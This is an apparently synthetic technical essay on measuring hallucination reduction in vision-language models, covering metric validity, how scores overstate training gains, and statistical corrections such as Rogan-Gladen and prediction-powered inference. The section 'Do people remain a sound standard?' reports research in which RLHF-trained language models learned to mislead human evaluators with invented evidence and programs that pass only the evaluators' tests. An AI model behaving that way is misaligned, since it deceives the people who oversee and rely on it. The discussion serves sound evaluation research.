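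The averages for the two models give little evidence about whether FaithScore ranks models as people do. InstructBLIP scored slightly higher than LLaVA both in human ratings (0.780 against 0.771) and on FaithScore (0.717 against 0.700), but with only two models, the orders would match by chance half the time. On a larger set of 1,000 images, LLaVA scored higher on FaithScore (0.836 against 0.809).

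*VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher correlations. In its method, GPT-4 extracts objects, attributes and relations from a description and matches them with a list that people wrote for the image. Faithfulness is the share of extracted items that match, and coverage is the share of the list that the description includes.

| What the descriptions cover | Images | Faithfulness, correlation with people | Coverage, correlation with people |
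|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 50 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Colors and counts of objects | 27 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Clothing colors and number of people | 34 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Positions | 50 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Relative sizes | 50 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

All the descriptions in this comparison came from InstructBLIP. The correlations suggest that VALOR-Eval can distinguish InstructBLIP's more accurate descriptions from its less accurate ones, but they don't show whether it would evaluate another model's descriptions the same way.

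In the same paper, Qiu and colleagues used 20 COCO images to measure how many of the false objects each method found, with a penalty for wrong flags. CHAIR scored 30% on LLaVA 1.5's descriptions, 11% on InstructBLIP's and 6% on GPT-4V's, while their own method, VALOR-Eval, scored between 82% and 90% on all three. GPT-4V ranked as the most faithful of the three models under CHAIR but the least faithful under VALOR-Eval. The sample is tiny (6% could be one object out of 17), but the result suggests that a metric's sensitivity depends on how a model writes, so preference training could change that sensitivity if it changes how the model writes.

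None of the models used to calculate the correlations in these three studies had preference training to reduce hallucinations. Yan and colleagues used BLIP2, InstructBLIP, InternLM-XComposer, LLaVA 1.5, MiniGPT-4, MiniGPT-v2, Otter, Qwen-VL and Shikra. Jing and colleagues used InstructBLIP and the original LLaVA, and Qiu and colleagues used only InstructBLIP. The only correlations for trained systems, 0.62 to 0.71, come from the eight systems in Yu and colleagues' tables and are much less certain.

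### How a valid score can misstate a gain

Even if the same correlations held for trained models, they would not show that a score measures improvement correctly. Suppose a score is always exactly 20 percentage points below the human rate. The correlation between them is a perfect 1. If training lowers the human rate from 50% to 40%, the relative reduction is 20%. The score falls from 30% to 20%, a relative reduction of 33%. More generally, if a score $s$ follows the human rate $h$ along a straight line, $s = a + bh$, then

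$$\text{relative reduction in the score} = \frac{b(h_0 - h_1)}{a + b h_0}$$

where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the human rates before and after training. This equals the human reduction only when $a$ is zero, but the correlation is the same whatever the value of $a$.

Agreement can also fail after training if the training removes some types of error more than others. For example, a hypothetical model might make two object errors and two other errors per description before training, then 0.5 object errors and 1.5 others afterward. A score that counts only object errors would fall by 75%, while the total number of errors would fall by 50%, from 4 to 2.

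A validation study could easily miss this. Here is the same model, B, together with three others that make equal numbers of both kinds of error:

| Model | Object errors | Other errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, before training | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| B, after training | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Across these five rows, the correlation between object errors and all errors is above 0.99 because C and D make far more of both than the others. The score would still overstate B's improvement by half and rank the trained B ahead of A, although both make two errors per description.

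Let $q$ be the share of errors that are object errors before training, $u$ the relative reduction in object errors and $v$ the relative reduction in other errors. Then

$$\text{reduction in all errors} = qu + (1 - q)v$$

For B, this is $0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.25$, or 50%. An object score overstates the gain when $u$ is larger than $v$ and understates it when $v$ is larger.

Researchers evaluating text-only outputs have found similar problems. BLEU scores a machine translation by comparing its wording with a human translation. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), BLEU's correlation with human judgments can exceed 0.9 across translation systems but stay below 0.5 for single sentences. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites earlier evidence that improvements between systems are hard to quantify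 with automated metrics.

For summaries, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found far lower agreement over pairs of systems with similar automated scores than over all pairs. The paper argues that including pairs with very different scores makes metrics look more reliable than they are in practice, since researchers mostly use them to compare systems with similar scores. These studies did not measure hallucinations in image descriptions, but the statistical problem is the same. Yan and colleagues' models had HQH hallucination rates from 15% to 67%, a much wider range than a developer usually faces when choosing between two versions of DPO.

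### Three ways training could weaken the agreement

Shorter outputs can lower a score even when recognition does not improve. Yan and colleagues gave the same models two equivalent requests, "Describe the image." and "Provide a description of the image." One version of InstructBLIP wrote 105 words on average for the first and 10 for the second. Its CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 15.1% to 3.7%, a relative reduction of 75%, without any training. RLHF-V's reduction on Object HalBench was almost exactly the same.

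A person would presumably also find fewer errors in ten words than in a hundred, so the score and the human check could still agree. That agreement would show that the output contains fewer errors, but not that the model sees better. Qiu and colleagues found the same trade-off across models. Emu2 had the highest average faithfulness of their ten models (75.0%) and the lowest coverage (8.1%), while GPT-4V had the highest coverage (28.0%) and the second-lowest faithfulness (54.6%). The effect of length on scores is therefore well established, but it is conjecture how much of the published gains from preference training it explains, apart from individual cases such as CHiP's lower object recall.

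Preference training might also shift errors to types the score ignores, but this is conjecture. A model that has learned to avoid doubtful objects might write more about the colors and positions of the objects it does mention, and make more mistakes there. The human labels for RLHF-V do not show this, since wrong positions and wrong numbers fell by larger proportions than false objects did. Errors in the broad "other" category might have followed a different pattern, but Yu and colleagues do not report their rate.

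The third possibility is that developers use the score itself to choose among training methods. Suppose ten training runs all have a true response-level hallucination rate of 12% on prompts like Object HalBench's. With 300 descriptions each and independent errors, the lowest of the ten measured rates would be about 9% on average. A developer who reports that run would claim a rate about a quarter lower than the others, although all ten are equally good. The runs describe the same images, so in practice their results would vary somewhat less. A human check on new images would not have this bias.

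Gunjal and colleagues showed a related effect for single outputs. When they picked the best-scoring of 16 LLaVA descriptions, the score improved much more than the accuracy. It is plausible but unproven that the choice of training methods has inflated published gains in the same way.

### Can a score still pick the better method?

A developer who only wants to know which of two methods works better may not need an accurate measure of the gain. If every method removes a similar mix of errors, an object score can overstate every improvement and still rank the methods correctly. Yu and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since Object HalBench overstated every reduction but ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did.

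The ranking of methods becomes unreliable when they remove different kinds of error. Starting from B's four errors, suppose method P leaves 0.5 object errors and 1.5 others, while method Q leaves 1 object error and 0.5 others. P does better on the object score, with a reduction of 75% against 50%. A person who counts every error would favor Q, with a reduction of 62.5% against 50%. Such a reversal occurred with POVID and HA-DPO, where POVID did better on AMBER's yes-or-no questions but people favored HA-DPO.

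Automated metrics may also rank methods incorrectly when the differences are small, even if the methods remove similar errors. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) found that two metrics for generated stories were poor at comparing pairs of systems, although they correlated highly with human ratings across all systems. Preference-training methods often differ only slightly. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), standard DPO lowered one automated measure by 15.33 points, and three variants lowered it by 12.67 to 17.00 points. The paper acknowledges that it has no independent human preference audit, so human judgments have not confirmed that the variant with the largest drop is the best.

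People can check how two trained models rank by comparing their outputs directly. In *LPOI* (2025), workers saw two answers in random order, one from a model trained with LPOI and the other from a version of the same model trained with DPO or mDPO. They chose the more accurate answer and gave reasons, and the majority choice decided each comparison. This is a sound way to check a ranking, but it shows little about the size of the gain, particularly because workers chose "tie" when both answers were factually incorrect.

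On balance, a large difference in object scores is reasonable evidence of which of two similar training methods reduces hallucinations more. A difference of two or three points is too small to tell, and the score is not a reliable way to compare methods that target different errors.

### Do people remain a sound standard?

Training a model can also affect the people who check its outputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with text and code in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their language models either answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, with an argument for each answer, or wrote programs to solve coding problems. The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning, using rewards that approximated human approval. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on human judgments of similar arguments and another on general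 preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs that way.

Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per answer. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that was correct barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted many more of the wrong outputs afterwards:

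| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking outputs from the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the models' wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments, and their faulty programs were harder to read but more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause.

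If the same thing happened with image descriptions, human evaluators could report an improvement that hadn't happened. In the first row of the table, evaluators caught 59.0% of the wrong answers before training and 34.9% afterwards. If 60% of a model's outputs were wrong both before and after training, evaluators who caught errors at those rates, and never marked a correct output as wrong, would report that the hallucination rate fell from 35% to 21%, a relative reduction of 41%.

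An effect that large seems unlikely for most image descriptions. An annotator can check whether there are three cups on a table by looking at the picture, whereas Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes to find the relevant evidence in a long passage. Annotators who mark spans also have to consider each claim separately. Wen and colleagues asked only whether an output was correct, and they suggest testing whether more detailed feedback is more robust. Yu and colleagues trained RLHF-V on corrections of specific false statements, which rewards persuasiveness less than training on overall approval does.

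Preference training may make visual errors harder for people to catch, but this remains conjecture because Wen and colleagues tested only text and code. The risk is probably higher for small or blurred objects, text that is hard to read, and long answers that argue for a conclusion. For example, LLaVA-RLHF wrote three paragraphs on why a kitchen photograph was taken in daytime, with a list of objects as evidence, which look somewhat like the arguments that misled Wen and colleagues' readers. The time annotators spend on each answer also matters. Jing and colleagues' annotators averaged 213 seconds, about 40 times the rough estimate for Yan and colleagues' expert.

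If training does have this effect, it makes the automated scores look less reliable. Suppose RLHF-V's annotators never marked a sound answer as faulty, but caught 90% of the faulty answers before training and only 80% afterwards. The true rates of faulty answers would then be 83% and 69%. That is a relative reduction of about 16%, instead of the 25.7% the annotators found, and is even further from the 75.8% reduction on Object HalBench.

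## How can a small human check correct an automated score?

If developers know how often a metric misses faulty outputs and how often it flags sound ones, they can calculate the true hallucination rate from the rate it reports. A few hundred human labels give a rough estimate of both error rates. The method comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is and worked out how to correct it.

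Suppose people label 200 random outputs from an untrained model and find 140 faulty and 60 sound. The metric flags 98 of the 140 faulty outputs, so its sensitivity is 98/140, or 0.70. It passes 57 of the 60 sound ones, so its specificity is 57/60, or 0.95.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the correction in a few lines. The flagged outputs are the faulty ones that the metric catches plus the sound ones that it flags by mistake. With $\theta$ as the true rate and $p$ as the observed rate,

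$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta)$$

Collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives

$$p = \theta\,(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) + (1 - \text{specificity})$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The denominator is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect metric and 0 for one that flags faulty and sound outputs at the same rate. At 0 the formula is undefined, because such a metric provides no information about the true rate.

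### Why the old labels are not enough

Now suppose preference training lowers the true rate from 70% to 50%, mostly by removing the kinds of error the metric can detect. Specificity stays at 0.95, but sensitivity drops from 0.70 to 0.40.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 70% | 50% |
| Rate the metric reports | 50.5% | 22.5% |
| Corrected with the sensitivity from before training | 70% | 27% |
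| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 70% | 50% |

The metric shows a relative reduction of 55%, but the true reduction is 29%. A developer who corrects both figures with the old sensitivity gets a reduction of about 62%, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 55%. A developer can detect the drop in sensitivity only from labels on the trained model's outputs, so people have to label outputs from both before and after training.

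Edwards and colleagues likewise advise epidemiologists to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately in each group they compare, unless there is good reason to assume that these values are the same across groups.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of labels can make the comparison between them less accurate. In the experiment, judge models graded two language models' answers to text questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic benchmark with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction using the shared labels widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

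That judge's $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The gap of 0.29 is close to the 0.30 in the invented example, where $J$ falls from 0.65 to 0.35. Fiedler compared two separate models rather than one model before and after training, so the experiment doesn't show how much preference training usually changes a judge's reliability. But it shows that a shared correction can get even the direction of a difference wrong.

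Sharing one correction between models can be unsafe even when the measured gap in $J$ is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically equal and the data were consistent with no gap in $J$, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler recommends that papers report sensitivity, specificity, $J$ and the difference in $J$ between models, all with confidence intervals.

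The correction is also unreliable when the true rate is low. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Using a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, they get a corrected rate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

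Well-trained models present the same problem. RLAIF-V's 12-billion-parameter model had a response-level hallucination rate of 4.5% on Object HalBench. If that benchmark's specificity were 0.95, the corrected rate would be below zero. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result means the assumed sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed rate. To correct a rate this low, developers would need labels on many outputs without hallucinations.

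### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more direct route that doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. They start with the metric's average on a large set of outputs and add the average difference between the human label and the metric's verdict on a small labelled set. With $f$ as the metric's verdict and $Y$ as the human label (1 for faulty, 0 for sound), $N$ unlabelled outputs and $n$ labelled ones,

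$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} f + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (Y - f)$$

In the example, suppose the metric flags 450 of 2,000 outputs after training, or 22.5%. People label another 200. Among those, the metric misses 60 faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5 sound ones. The metric therefore understates the share of faulty outputs by (60 − 5)/200, or 27.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 22.5% + 27.5% = 50%.

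The same formula works for counts. A developer could use it to estimate the average number of hallucinated spans per description from an object score and a small set of human-marked descriptions. The approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the differences and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of the metric's verdicts. When $N$ is large, the width depends mainly on how consistently the metric agrees with people. A metric that is wrong by the same amount every time costs nothing in precision, however large the error.

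A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the metric's verdicts by a weight $\lambda$ in both parts of the formula. Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the metric is biased, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

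### Is the correction worth the trouble?

People have to label outputs for any of these methods, and the labels already give an estimate without help from the metric. For the invented example, with 200 labels for each model and 2,000 further outputs scored only by the metric, the 95% margins are:

| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.9 points |
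| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±9.2 points | ±15.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.4 points | ±7.2 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±5.2 points | ±6.4 points |

After training, a developer would do better to ignore the metric than to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to it. With 200 human labels, PPI++ is only as precise as about 238 labels would be without the metric. Prediction-powered inference is much more useful with a better metric. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9 and half the outputs were faulty, the basic version would have a margin of ±4.9 points, the same as 400 human labels would give without the metric.

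In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction is better than labelling alone for judge models. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both for the correction to be better, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

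Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels can be enough for an interval shorter than 10 points. In that example the corrected accuracy is close to zero, where the limit of the scale cuts off part of the interval. With the same judge and an accuracy of 50%, their variance formula implies that it would take about 640 labels. (They define a positive as a correct answer, as Fiedler does, so sensitivity in those papers corresponds to specificity here.)

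Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, which matches the table above. Fiedler also found PPI++ with separate labels for each model to be the most dependable method tested. On the biology questions, where the judge was too poor for any correction to fully fix the comparison, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

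A weak judge also does little to reduce the number of human labels needed. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If a hallucination judge were right that often on both faulty and sound outputs, and half the outputs were faulty, even unlimited verdicts would narrow the margin of error from human labels alone by only about 7%. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, so that the analysis can concentrate on those cases.

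### What each method assumes

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the automated judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled outputs as in the outputs under evaluation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the assumption that the judge does better than random guessing. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average difference between human and metric scores is the same in both sets, which holds if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones under evaluation.

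Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works when the true rate changes. A developer could label one dataset and apply the resulting correction to another with more or fewer errors, as long as the judge is as accurate on faulty outputs in one dataset as in the other, and likewise on sound outputs. Preference training can also break that condition by changing which errors remain. In the invented example, using labels from before training to estimate the rate after training gives 27% with the Rogan-Gladen correction and 42% with prediction-powered inference, both too low. With a fresh random sample from the trained model, both methods give 50%, so there is little reason to accept the Rogan-Gladen correction's wider margin.

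The usual formulas also assume that earlier results didn't influence the choice of outputs to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation rely on such a fixed sampling plan, and develops a method for ranking models when the choice of comparisons depends on earlier votes. Without such a method, a developer who labels 100 outputs, dislikes the result and labels more can't rely on the standard interval.

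All of these methods treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or settle their differences by a rule fixed in advance. If annotators miss an eighth of the faulty outputs, the corrected score won't account for them either.

### A sound human check

Both models should answer the same prompts about the same images, because some images are harder than others. This also narrows the margin of error if the analysis keeps the answers paired. In RLAIF-V's human check of the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of faulty answers fell from 98 to 65 out of 146. That is a drop of 22.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. If the net drop of 33 came from 40 answers that became sound and 7 that became faulty, the paired margin would be about 8 points. The published rates don't show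 how many answers changed in each direction.

Annotators should not know which model wrote an answer. The simplest way to ensure this is to mix both models' answers in random order and remove the model names. This works less well if training makes answers noticeably shorter, since annotators may soon guess which model is which.

The outputs for labelling should be a random sample that includes those the metric passed, because checking only flagged outputs cannot reveal the faults it missed. Walter observes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that medical studies usually confirm only positive results. In the invented example, people who checked only flagged outputs would find that 97% of the flags were right before training (98 of 101) and 89% afterwards (40 of 45). The metric would seem nearly as good as before, because the 60 faulty outputs it missed after training would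 all be among the 155 that nobody checked.

At least two people should label each answer independently, and the paper should report how often they agreed and how it combined their labels. With only one annotator, readers can't tell whether the images were difficult or the annotator was careless. Labeling errors by type is worth the extra time because it shows whether training changed the mix of errors, which is the most likely cause of a change in the automated score's sensitivity.

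Average answer length and the number of objects mentioned should appear next to every rate, since correcting a score doesn't remove the advantage of shorter answers.

### How many answers to label

For a rate $r$ measured on $n$ answers, the approximate 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

The 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model had a human rate of 44.5% on 146 answers. The standard error is √(0.445 × 0.555/146), or 0.041, which gives a 95% margin of about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 53%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 380 answers.

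The relative reduction is also uncertain. For the same model, people found a reduction of 33.7%, with an approximate 95% interval of 18% to 46% if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. That interval is too wide to distinguish most training methods from one another, but it is well below the 80.7% reduction on Object HalBench, so sampling error in the human check alone cannot explain the gap.

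Object HalBench has only 300 descriptions, so people could label all of them instead of correcting the score. Two annotators checking 300 descriptions from each of two models would make 1,200 judgments. This would take 71 hours at 213 seconds each, the average for FaithScore's annotators, and cost just over €1,000 at the roughly €15 an hour that SHEEP's annotators earned. That is too much to spend on every experiment during development but modest for the final result in a paper. Corrections make more sense for automated tests with thousands of outputs.

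### What the published checks did

The human checks of RLHF-V and RLAIF-V used the same 146 prompts before and after training. People labelled every answer regardless of its metric score, so the checks included outputs that a metric would have passed. But two thirds of the prompts came from MMHal-Bench, so the overall rates can't directly correct a score for long descriptions.

Only RLHF-V's check had labels by type. The description of the MHumanEval protocol doesn't cover the number of annotators, blinding or agreement.

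Yu and colleagues accounted for answer length when they developed RLAIF-V. They dropped training pairs in which the better answer was too short, which kept the average length difference between better and worse answers below one word. They also adjusted for length in the score that picks the best of several answers. Without the adjustment, the answers selected from 64 by LLaVA 1.5 were 7.7 words shorter than its ordinary answers, and with it they were 3.9 words longer. These figures don't measure how preference training changes the length of a model's answers.

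Other studies had some of the missing features. LPOI showed workers the answers in random order, SHEEP reported agreement figures, and Wen and colleagues hid which outputs came from the trained model. But SHEEP didn't compare models before and after preference training, and Wen and colleagues studied only text and code.

The totals in the RLHF-V and RLAIF-V papers are not enough to correct the automated scores, because calculating a metric's sensitivity and specificity requires both the metric's and people's verdicts on the same answers. MHumanEval takes all its prompts from Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench, so a developer could run the matching automated test on the answers people labelled. A table of both verdicts for each answer, before and after training, would be enough to calculate the two rates for each model.
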